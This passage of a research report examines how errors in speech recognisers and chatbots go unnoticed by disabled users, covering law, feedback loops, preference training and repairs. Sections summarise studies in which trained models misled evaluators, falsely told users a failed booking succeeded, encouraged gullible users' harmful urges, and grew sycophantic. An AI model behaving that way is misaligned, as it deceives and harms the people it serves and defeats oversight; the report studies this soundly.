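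Enforcement of the anti-discrimination rules also depends mostly on complaints. Patients normally have 180 days to complain to the federal health department's civil rights office, and an invented sentence in a note could easily go unnoticed for longer. Patients can also sue, but they may recover little. Jane Cummings, who is deaf and legally blind, sued a physical therapy provider that refused to provide a sign-language interpreter. In her case, *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that people cannot recover damages for emotional distress under the Rehabilitation Act or the Affordable Care Act.

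Patients may not be able to count on the government to look for violations itself. *Building A Disability Inclusive AI Ecosystem* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the American Association of People with Disabilities, said the federal government had become significantly less ambitious about regulating. An administration can rewrite regulations, including the one on translation, but only Congress can repeal the laws behind them.

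### European law

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who is eligible for public benefits. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

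| Rule in the AI Act | Starts | Before harm, or after a complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation | February 2025 | Before |
| High-risk systems must meet EU accessibility requirements | December 2027 or August 2028 | Before |
| People must be able to oversee and override high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Before |
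| Right to complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act | August 2026 | After |
| Right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems | In practice, probably December 2027 | After, when the affected person asks |

The ban offers the users in this report less protection than it seems to, because it covers only systems that exploit a vulnerability in a way that distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It could cover an app that manipulates people with intellectual disabilities into ruinous purchases, but not a speech recogniser that transcribes aphasic speech badly, because bad transcription doesn't exploit anyone.

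The oversight rule is closer to what these users need, because it assigns checking to trained staff at the organisation using the system. These staff must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust it, and reject its output. The rule does not ensure that they know what a particular speaker meant. It also leaves out most ordinary dictation, chatbot and photo-description apps, which are not on the high-risk list.

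Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain, so a relative or a disability organisation could do so on behalf of users who have noticed nothing. Groups have already brought such cases under other laws. The AI Incident Database records that 15 human rights groups took the French government to court in October 2024 over an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, alleging that it discriminated against disabled people and single mothers.

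An explanation does not oblige anyone to correct an error, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, normally within a month. This right also depends on someone noticing the mistake and requesting a correction.

The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to products and services including smartphones, cash machines, online shops, consumer banking and e-books. Companies must meet its requirements before they sell, and so before any customer is harmed. For example, a device that uses speech must also offer an alternative to speaking. A company's help desk, if it has one, must give information about accessibility in forms that disabled customers can use, which could make it easier for them to find the right channel.

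The law does not cover health care in general, and it sets no limit on errors. A banking app can offer voice and text input, meet the accessibility rules, and still misrecognize the speech of a customer with dysarthria far more often than that of other customers. When a company breaks the rules, consumers can go to court or to a public authority, and an association can act for them with their approval.

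## Why developers do not learn of the errors

Complaints rarely reach the company that built the software, so developers mostly judge a product by whether users come back, how they rate the answers and whether they correct them. These signals can miss users the product serves badly. Some of these users leave, and developers train the next version on data from fewer people like them. Others stay because they haven't noticed the errors, so their continued use looks like success.

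### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled the first process, using a speech recogniser as their opening example. In each round, the developer trains a system on data from its current users, and some of them leave because of its errors. The size of group k in the next round is

next users(k) = current users(k) × ν(error(k)) + new users(k)

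where ν is the share of people who stay, which falls as the error rate rises. In the simplest version, ν is 1 minus the error rate, so a group with a 30% error rate loses 30% of its members. The developer minimises the average error over all current users, which gives each group a weight equal to its share of them.

Imagine a voice assistant with 900 typical users and 100 who often pause while speaking. The developer must choose one waiting time for everyone. Let x be 0 at the best wait for typical users and 1 at the best wait for people who pause. In this invented example, the error rates are

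typical users: 5% + 40% × x²
users who pause: 5% + 40% × (1 − x)²

The average error is then lowest when x equals the share of users who pause. If 45 typical users and 5 who pause join each round, the first three rounds look like this:

| Round | Typical users | Users who pause | x | Error, typical | Error, users who pause | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 0.10 | 5.4% | 37.4% | 8.6% |
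| 2 | 896 | 68 | 0.07 | 5.2% | 39.6% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 895 | 46 | 0.05 | 5.1% | 41.2% | 6.9% |

The assistant is getting worse for people who pause, and the average error falls every round only because these people are leaving. The developer might see the falling average and think the assistant is improving. With the original mix of users, the average in round 3 would be 8.7%. If the process continues, the group of people who pause shrinks to about 11, with an error rate of 44%.

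This can happen even when the groups start out the same size. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups began with 1,000 users each and almost equal accuracy. Random differences gave one group slightly more weight, and in most runs the other group's accuracy collapsed some time after round 300.

### Training for the worst-off group

Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimising the error of the worst-off group instead of the average error. For the voice assistant, that means setting x to 0.5, which gives both groups an error rate of 15%. Both groups then lose users at the same rate, and people who pause remain 10% of the total. But the error rate for typical users almost triples, and the assistant has 900 users in round 2 instead of 964. A company that mainly wants more users would prefer to minimise the average. The trade-off is unusually severe here because one waiting time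 has to suit everyone. It would be much smaller in a system that adapted to each speaker.

Developers often don't know which users belong to which group, so the method works with individual examples. It minimises the average of

(loss − η)² when the loss is above η, and 0 otherwise

where the loss measures how wrong the system is on one example and η is a threshold. If η is 0.2, an example with a loss of 0.3 counts as 0.01, while one with a loss of 0.6 counts as 0.16, or sixteen times as much. The researchers prove that a closely related quantity is never smaller than the average loss of any group above a chosen size. Reducing it therefore protects groups that nobody has identified. One weakness is that a corrupted recording also produces a high loss, and the method gives it extra weight too.

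Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on software that predicts the next word of a tweet. They had 1,000 crowd workers retype tweets in either African American English or Standard American English, rate the software and say whether they would keep using it. They then used the answers to simulate later rounds. For African American English, worst-group training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. These results are encouraging, but the researchers assigned the dialects, so many workers may not have been typing in their own. The study also simulated whether users stayed or left and did not observe it.

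### When users stay because they notice nothing

The model assumes that people react to the errors they get, which is reasonable for some systems. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), which extends this kind of model to other fairness rules, gives the example of speaker verification, where software identifies people by their voices. People know immediately when this software wrongly rejects them, but they may not realize that a fluent transcript is wrong.

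A more realistic assumption is that people leave because of the errors they notice, which is e × d in the notation of the opening section. Suppose the users who pause also have aphasia and a detection rate of 0.1, while typical users have a rate of 0.9. In round 1, the users with aphasia would notice errors in 3.7% of their messages and typical users in 4.9%. The badly served group would then be more loyal. This would help it keep its share of the training data, but a developer who treats loyalty as satisfaction would conclude that the assistant suits these users particularly well. A survey might not correct that impression, since most of the people with aphasia whom Mei and colleagues asked were fairly satisfied with speech recognition.

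Worst-group training can't solve this problem alone, because it works only if the developer knows which outputs are wrong. If the developer assumes that any transcript the user left unchanged was correct, an unnoticed error has a loss of zero.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to assess 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. A developer who looked only for clear signs of trouble would have found just 12% of the failures.

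A user who stays silent may still have noticed the error. The most common pattern was what the researchers call a "walkaway", in which the user stops writing although the problem is unsolved. Many of these users probably knew the answer was bad. In a "confidence trap", by contrast, the user accepts a wrong answer that sounds certain. Of all conversations, 63% contained only one user message, which left no room for a reaction. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible.

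Newer models fail less often. When four of them answered 2,000 of the old messages, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this provides little evidence about users, because the people who wrote the messages never saw the new answers.

A follow-up paper, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), compared users by their skill with AI, as judged by a language model. For the least skilled users, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. For the most skilled, the figures were 64% and 22.1%. Multiplying the two rates for each group gives invisible failures in about 21% of the least skilled users' conversations and 14% of the most skilled users'.

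The people who objected least also had the fewest failures, but they asked for much simpler things. When the researchers held task complexity and conversation length fixed, less skilled users succeeded less often and their failures were less often visible, which fits the pattern in this report's title. However, the model that rated skill counted questioning the AI's answers as a sign of skill, so the link between skill and visible failures is partly true by definition. Skill with AI is also different from language ability, and the study had no information about disabilities.

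### What users' ratings reward

Developers also use people's reactions to train models. In preference training, people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If people approve of every answer except those in which they notice an error, the approval rate is

approval = 1 − e × d

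Training on approval therefore reduces the errors that people notice. It can do this by lowering the error rate, e, which is what the developer wants, or by lowering the share of errors that users notice, d. A model that is wrong 20% of the time and whose users notice half of its errors has an approval rate of 90%. A model that is wrong 30% of the time and whose users notice a fifth of its errors has an approval rate of 94%, so training would favour the less accurate model.

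Ratings also give less weight to people who miss errors. In the voice assistant example, suppose nobody leaves, but the developer minimises the errors that users notice. Users with aphasia are 10% of the total and notice 10% of the assistant's errors, while the others are 90% and notice 90%. The first group's weight in training is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or about 1.2%, and its error rate is 44%, which happens to be the same as when almost the whole group had left. People can therefore stay and still have almost no influence on the next version.

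Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes an unwanted behaviour more common. They focus on sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose a model either agrees with such a belief or corrects it, and every reply of the same kind gets the same reward. Their result then reduces to

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × gap)

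where the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β is how strongly the developer trains for reward. If the model agrees 20% of the time, the gap is 0.5 and β is 1, agreement rises to about 29%. If raters favour corrections, the gap is negative and the same training reduces sycophancy. The outcome therefore depends on the raters, and a patient who welcomes replies that confirm his delusion pushes the gap in the wrong direction.

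### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether preference training makes errors harder for people to detect. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know whether a model had produced an output before or after the training.

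For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on judgements of similar answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly used a few simple tests to check programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
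|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed. In the second row, the evaluators' detection rate fell from 59% to 35%. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. All the evaluators were competent at the task, and the researchers did not study how the effect varies with ability. The results therefore don't show whether weaker readers would be misled more.

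Later work has cast serious doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received none of the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether the answer was right.

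Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or the other two experiments. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, which weakens the programming result.

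The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary preference training. But the faulty set-up resembles the situation of some users in this report, because the reward model scored answers about a passage it had not been given, much as a blind person has to judge a description of a photo they cannot see. The repeat experiment suggests that training can improve accuracy when the judge has access to the source, and that a judge without access contributes little.

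### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. Another copy of the model played the users in all but one task, which used GPT-4o-mini. In a ticket-booking task, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Until they tried to travel, every user's d for the failed booking was close to zero.

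In another task, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Most rated sensible advice highly, but a few, whom the researchers described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, preferred encouragement. Even when these were only 2% of users, the chatbot learned in training to encourage their urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do so even when these users' descriptions did not mention gullibility.

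A developer could easily miss this, because when 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims of success in the booking task, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

The study used simulated users, and the researchers decided what the susceptible ones would like. The study is good evidence of what training can do with such ratings, but not of how many real people give them. None of the simulated users had a language disorder. A model could perhaps learn to recognise aphasic writing in the same way if people with aphasia gave high ratings to answers that others would reject.

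### Ratings in real products

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a trial liked it. The company began withdrawing it within days and later called the release the wrong decision.

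Users of other chatbots also sometimes approve of questionable replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, along with ratings that users had submitted separately. They looked for replies that could distort people's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe distortion of beliefs, the most common severe problem, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, not harm itself, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

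Some developers now treat ratings more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose developers tried to predict users' thumbs-up ratings and train on the predictions. Users often rated the final answer but not the clarifying questions before it, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. This bias could be especially harmful for someone with aphasia, who may need the chatbot to ask whether they really meant Monday. The developers stopped training directly on the predictions and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking answers.

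Users' written replies contain more information than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but they share the same basic weakness. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on them improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a small model to estimate from users' reactions whether they were satisfied. The model's training examples include people who are politely unhappy or who settle for a poor result, so it might recognise someone who has noticed an error and given up. But the model is not given what the assistant did, and it cannot distinguish a user who received a correct answer from one who is happy with a wrong answer.

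### Supervising work that one cannot judge

In AI safety, scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system whose work the supervisor can't reliably judge. In the hardest case, the system is more capable than any available human, so nobody can simply look up whether it was right. Wen and colleagues mention several proposals for helping the supervisor, such as dividing a task into smaller parts or having models criticise each other's answers.

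Most of the errors in this report are easier to deal with, because there are already people and models better able than the user to detect them. Someone who hears well can compare a transcript with the recording, a sighted person can read the label on a tin, and a bilingual nurse can check a translation. Newer models can also check older ones, as Claude did for Potts and Sudhof. The main exception is a message that a communication aid builds from a few words, because only the user knows what they meant.

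Developers may not employ these checkers. Wen and colleagues note that judgements by experts with unlimited time are too expensive for large-scale training. Measuring an error rate is much cheaper. If 21% of a group's messages contain errors, checking a random sample of 400 gives an estimate within about 4 percentage points 95% of the time. The developer would still have to find users with aphasia, get their permission to keep recordings and pay somebody to listen to them. A company whose users stay and give good ratings may see no reason to do that. It would also have to act on what the checkers found, which OpenAI failed to do when its expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o.

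## Technical repairs and their limits

Developers who do learn of the errors can try to lower the error rate (e), help users notice errors (which raises d), or make errors easier to correct (which raises c). For a user who is poor at checking, lowering the error rate does far more than improving detection. If a user notices one error in ten and gets 90% of those fixed, 91% of the errors remain. Halving the error rate halves the number of remaining errors, but doubling the detection rate reduces it by only about a tenth.

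### Training on atypical speech

The Speech Accessibility Project records people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke, and runs contests for speech recognisers trained on the recordings. Zheng and colleagues report that in the first contest, unmodified Whisper had a word error rate of 17.8% and the winning system 8.1%. People with Parkinson's dominated the first contest's data but are the smallest group in the second contest's hidden tests. On those tests, Nguyen and colleagues reached a word error rate of 11.7%, against an official baseline of 21.5%, with a public Nvidia recogniser trained on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people.

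Nguyen and colleagues also grouped 124 new speakers by Whisper's error rate on their speech, then compared the Nvidia recogniser before and after training. The table gives the share of characters the recogniser got wrong in sentences that were not in the training data.

| Whisper's character error rate for the speaker | Before training | After training | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
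| 5% to 15% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15% to 30% | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Training helped most where recognition was worst, but in the last group almost a third of the characters were still wrong. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether people could use the system at that error rate. They also found that for new speakers the character error rate was 2.6% on sentences that other people had recorded for training and 6.4% on new sentences. The untrained recogniser did worse on the training sentences than on the new ones, so the training sentences were not easier. A test that reuses training sentences will therefore make a system look better than it is.

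There is less evidence for aphasia. Nguyen and colleagues' results by condition include only four people who had had a stroke, and do not separate aphasia from dysarthria. *AS-ASR* (2025) trained a very small version of Whisper on a mixture of aphasic speech and public talks, which lowered its word error rate on aphasic speech from 75.5% to 45.4%. The gain is large, but the starting point was so poor that we can infer little about how much training would help the best recognisers. Training also can't reveal that a person who clearly said "table" meant "bed".

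### A recogniser for one person

*DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, adapted Whisper to his own voice. He wrote and recorded 765 sentences in Portuguese, a total of 3 hours and 22 minutes, and trained the model on a desktop computer. On 100 new sentences written by his colleague Fernando Lobo, the large Whisper model's word error rate fell from 30.4% to 12.4%. Condado now uses the adapted model in a phone app that repeats what he says in a synthetic voice, for instance when he orders coffee.

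*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harder case, a Czech teenager with severe dysarthria and a permanent opening in the windpipe. Strangers cannot understand the teenager's speech at all, and Whisper large-v3 got no words right. The researchers recorded nearly 38 hours over 137 sessions. The teenager found reading sentences aloud tedious and spoke of "a sense of futility", so most sessions used scripted conversations about the teenager's interests, with a synthetic voice playing the other character. These produced 420 words per session, compared with 230 for reading.

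On 25 short recordings, the finished recogniser had a character error rate of 57%. Four of the teenager's assistants averaged 71% on the same recordings, though the best of them, who was also one of the researchers, had a rate of 42%. In person, people who know the teenager can also read lips and ask the teenager to repeat things. The teenager considers the system useful despite its high error rate, which has to be judged against the alternatives.

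Both users did much of the work themselves. At the project's usual three sessions a week, 137 sessions take most of a year. Condado needed far less speech, but he could also write the software.

People with aphasia may find the recordings harder to make. The method depends on knowing which words each recording contains, so if a person reads "bed" aloud as "table" and nobody catches it, the recogniser would be trained to match the sound of "table" to the word "bed". Hearing each line first, as the Czech teenager did, removes the need to read, but the speaker must still repeat the line accurately, which is particularly difficult for people with conduction aphasia.

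Recording a few everyday phrases might be more realistic. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the character error rate was 0.75% for sentences that the same person had recorded for training, and 5% for new sentences from people in the training data. The researchers therefore suggest that users' own recordings could be valuable, but they have not tested this. A recogniser trained on "I need my tablets" might also write that when the person says "I don't need my tablets".

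### Waiting longer

Condado presses a button when he starts speaking and again when he finishes, so his app doesn't have to infer from a pause that he is done. The Czech teenager has quadriplegia and needs hands-free control, so the teenager's system allows pauses of up to two seconds. Its total delay is about 2.5 seconds, which the teenager finds acceptable because human listeners usually take longer.

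A voice assistant for the public has to choose how long to wait for a speaker to finish, without knowing who is speaking. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* tested four settings for this wait on recordings of 41 people who stutter.

| Setting based on | Utterances cut off | Median delay after speech |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| People with a mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
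| People with a moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| People with a severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

The first extra 1.2 seconds of waiting prevents 19 cut-offs per 100 utterances, and the next 1.4 seconds prevents only four more. Letting users choose how long the system waits would spare those who don't need the extra time, but it would only work if those who do need it can find the setting.

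The same study made the recogniser rely more on expected text, penalised extra words, and deleted fillers and unlikely repetitions. It used recordings from 50 other people who stutter to adjust a few settings. Together, these changes lowered the average word error rate from 25.4% to 9.9%. This repair takes little effort and is effective for stuttering, although relying on expected text may make the remaining errors harder to notice.

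Researchers seldom ask the people affected to evaluate repairs like these. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech. Fewer than 20% reported any collaboration with people who stutter or speech therapists, and only seven papers involved them in evaluation.

### Stopping invented text

*Calm-Whisper* traced much of Whisper's invented text to a few attention heads, the components that select which earlier text the decoder uses to choose the next piece. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of 8,732 clips of city sounds. Switching off three of the 20 heads in each layer lowered this to 24%. *Calm-Whisper* then switched them back on and retrained only those three, using 105 hours of non-speech audio paired with blank transcripts. The rate fell to 15.5%, while the word error rate on clear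 English speech rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%.

Retraining the whole decoder in the same way stopped it from producing text for almost all of the noise clips, but its word error rate on real speech was then 100%. A low rate of invented text on noise is therefore useful evidence only alongside a test on speech, because a recogniser that never writes anything would score perfectly on noise.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, left Whisper's weights alone and adjusted the numbers passing through its encoder. They identified a small set of features that tend to accompany invented text, then shifted them in the opposite direction. The share of non-speech clips for which Whisper large-v3 produced text that passed its built-in filter fell from 86.88% to 27.33%. But the word error rate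 on clear English rose from 2.1% to 3.7%, and the character error rate on a set of Mandarin recordings rose from 10.5% to 66.2%, partly because the tool that finds the features had not been trained on Chinese speech.

The Mandarin result shows that a repair tuned on one kind of speech can badly damage recognition of another, so atypical speakers may also be at risk. Neither study tested people with aphasia, and nor did *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which describes a system for whispered speech. That system produced text for 4.5% of noise-only files, compared with 25% to 36% for competing systems.

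The invented sentences in *Careless Whisper* came from recordings of people speaking, so a repair that works on traffic noise might not prevent them. It might also delete real words if it mistakes weak speech for noise. Nadrchal and colleagues had to build their own speech detector because standard ones could not reliably tell the teenager's voice from other sounds. Researchers could test whether a repair helps people with aphasia by transcribing the AphasiaBank segments with and without it and counting both the invented sentences and the lost words.

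### Reading back, asking and marking

Condado's app also lets him detect and correct errors, because he hears the synthetic voice and repeats himself if it gets something wrong. This works in conversation, where the listener is still there, but a written message may already have been sent. Some errors are also inaudible, such as when the recogniser writes "I scream" for "ice cream". As Condado and Lobo point out, that is harmless when spoken aloud, but it would matter in a text.

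Reading a message back helps only users who can understand the voice and remember what they said. Hong and Findlater's listening test showed that this check is unreliable even for people without a language disorder. For someone with aphasia or a poor memory, an app could read one short phrase at a time, repeat it on request and show a picture beside it. We can't judge from Condado's experience how well that would work, because his difficulty is with speech, not language.

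Another approach is to ask the speaker about doubtful words in the transcript. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) presents a system that estimates which words a clearer recording would correct, quotes the words on either side, and asks the speaker to repeat what came between. A language model then puts the answer into the transcript and is allowed to change only that stretch. On recordings of meetings, this removed 23% of word errors, with up to six interruptions a minute, when a synthetic voice supplied the answers, and 16% when the answers came from a microphone close to the original speaker.

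No real speaker answered a question in these tests, and the errors came from distant microphones. Repeating a word more clearly corrects that kind of error, but someone with dysarthria may produce the same slurred word again. The question is also hard for someone with aphasia, who has to understand it, recall the exact words they said between two other words, and repeat them. Parashar and colleagues warn that speakers whose accents or styles are rare in training data might face more interruptions, but they did not measure this.

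"Did you say Wednesday?" is easier to answer because a nod is enough, but it also suggests an answer. A user who has been misunderstood repeatedly, like the 46-year-old in the opening section, might simply agree.

Software can also mark doubtful words without interrupting the user. *RAS* (2026) trains a recogniser to write a placeholder where it is probably wrong, using examples in which the researchers replaced its past mistakes with placeholders. Software could also mark the places where several transcripts disagree, much as the merged image descriptions did for blind users. Even someone who reads little can easily spot a gap, but they still have to remember the missing word to fill it.

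Unflagged text can also be wrong. In Parashar and colleagues' transcripts of the meeting recordings, about 21% of the word pieces were errors that a clearer recording would have fixed. When the researchers set their system so that 70% of its flags were right, it caught about a third of these errors. By a rough calculation, a user who trusted all the unflagged text would still be misled by about 16% of its word pieces.

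### Answering only when confident

A system that uses abstention answers only if its confidence, usually the probability the model assigns to its own answer, is above a threshold. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know." This can replace an error that a user might miss with a non-answer that almost anyone would notice. But it can help some groups much more than others.

In a hypothetical case, a speech recogniser transcribes 900 messages from typical speakers and 100 from speakers with aphasia, and the developer then adds a threshold.

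| | Typical speakers | Speakers with aphasia | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a threshold | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) |
| Messages above the threshold | 800 | 60 | 860 |
| Correct among those | 760 of 800 (95%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | 793 of 860 (92%) |

The threshold raises average accuracy from 87% to 92%, but it also widens the accuracy gap between the groups from 30 points to 40. Speakers with aphasia get a blank for 40% of their messages, compared with 11% for typical speakers. Out of every 100 messages, they receive 27 wrong ones instead of 40, but they also lose 27 correct ones. The remaining messages are less reliable than before, even though the system now presents them as high-confidence.

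A threshold raises a group's accuracy only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. In the example, it removes 56% of the wrong messages and 6% of the right ones for typical speakers, but about 33% of the wrong messages and 45% of the right ones for speakers with aphasia. The other 27 wrong messages from speakers with aphasia pass because the filter can check the model's confidence but not what the person said. "Can have penicillin" is an ordinary phrase, and a recogniser may give it a high probability even when the patient said "can't".

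Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real models. They tested models on five collections of photos, texts and chest X-rays, and average accuracy rose in all five as the models answered fewer questions. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the questions raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In a test of identifying hair colour in photos, the worst group's accuracy fell as the models answered fewer questions.

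The models made unusually many confident errors on the worst-performing groups, often because they had learned a shortcut. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, for example, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then confidently miss the fluid in patients who have not yet been treated, when finding it matters most. When Jones and colleagues first used worst-group training to make accuracy similar across groups, abstention improved accuracy for every group. This training required knowing who belonged to which group. They did not test speech, but a speech recogniser could plausibly use expected phrases as a similar shortcut.

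### Whether confidence means the same for everyone

A confidence score is well calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the outputs with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A single threshold is fair only if the score is well calibrated for each group. Easy cases can dominate the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, so *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) also reports the largest mismatch at any confidence level, which can reveal a small set of badly misjudged outputs.

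Whisper's confidence scores are unreliable when the sound is poor. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) added heavy noise to speech and found that 10% to 20% of all word pieces were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7. Lowering the confidence of suspicious pieces reduced the average calibration error by 58% in the noisiest conditions. This makes a confidence threshold more useful, but it doesn't correct any words. Aparin and colleagues report that invented text also often has high confidence, which is one reason Whisper's own filter misses it.

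Evidence from disordered speech is more indirect. In *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* (2026), one recogniser's average confidence correlated at 0.50 with speaking rate, but only at 0.15 to 0.27 with measures of how distinctly people produced different sounds. A confidence threshold might therefore reject correct transcripts of slow speakers and accept incorrect transcripts of faster ones. The study used confidence to estimate disorder severity and did not check it against transcription errors.

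None of these studies measured how often a recogniser is right at each confidence level for people with aphasia or dysarthria. Researchers could readily test this on existing recordings, since AphasiaBank and the Speech Accessibility Project already have human transcripts. Nadrchal and colleagues chose a threshold for their single speaker rather than a general one. Their system discards any transcript with an average confidence below 0.712, the value that gave the fewest errors on a set of the teenager's own recordings. Other users could have a personal threshold too, but each would first have to record speech for somebody to transcribe.

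## Who should do the checking

Even a speech recogniser tuned to one person's voice makes mistakes. The job of catching them usually falls to the user, who is there when the output appears and often knows what it should say. But a user who cannot read the transcript, see the tin an app is identifying, or doubt a chatbot's reply will struggle to catch them.

### The argument for checking by providers

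A provider here means any organisation that supplies the output, whether it developed the system or, like a clinic, uses it on other people. The argument for giving providers more of the work has four premises:

1. The provider can foresee that the system will make errors for these users.
2. The users cannot reliably find the errors themselves.
3. The provider can find them at reasonable cost.
4. The users have no equally good alternative to the system.

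If all four hold, the provider is exposing people to a harm that it can predict and prevent but they cannot. It therefore has a duty to check for them, and to check more where they are less able to do so themselves. Food safety works similarly. Shoppers can see whether an apple is bruised but not whether tinned meat contains bacteria, so the manufacturer has to test the meat.

The invented users in the opening section also illustrate a practical reason to check the worst-served users' messages first. Someone who checks 100 messages from the best-served user and 100 from the worst-served can fix about twelve times as many errors for the worst-served user. Giving both users the same final error rate would be much harder, because the provider would have to catch about 92% of the errors that the worst-served user, who has poor oversight, misses. Checking that user's messages first removes more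 errors for the same amount of checking, but it doesn't guarantee equal results.

### A text message, a medical note and a benefits claim

How well the premises hold depends on what the person is using the system for.

| Premise | Text to a friend | Medical note | Benefits claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider can foresee errors | In general, but it may not know who has aphasia | Yes, the clinic knows the diagnosis | Yes, especially for disability benefits |
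| The user cannot reliably find them | Depends on reading ability | Often true, as the patient may never see the note | Often true, as a refusal may not reveal the error |
| The provider can check at reasonable cost | Yes for reading the text aloud, no for human review | Yes for allergies, medicines and doses | Yes for refusals and reductions |
| The user has no equally good alternative | Often false | Mostly true | Mostly true |

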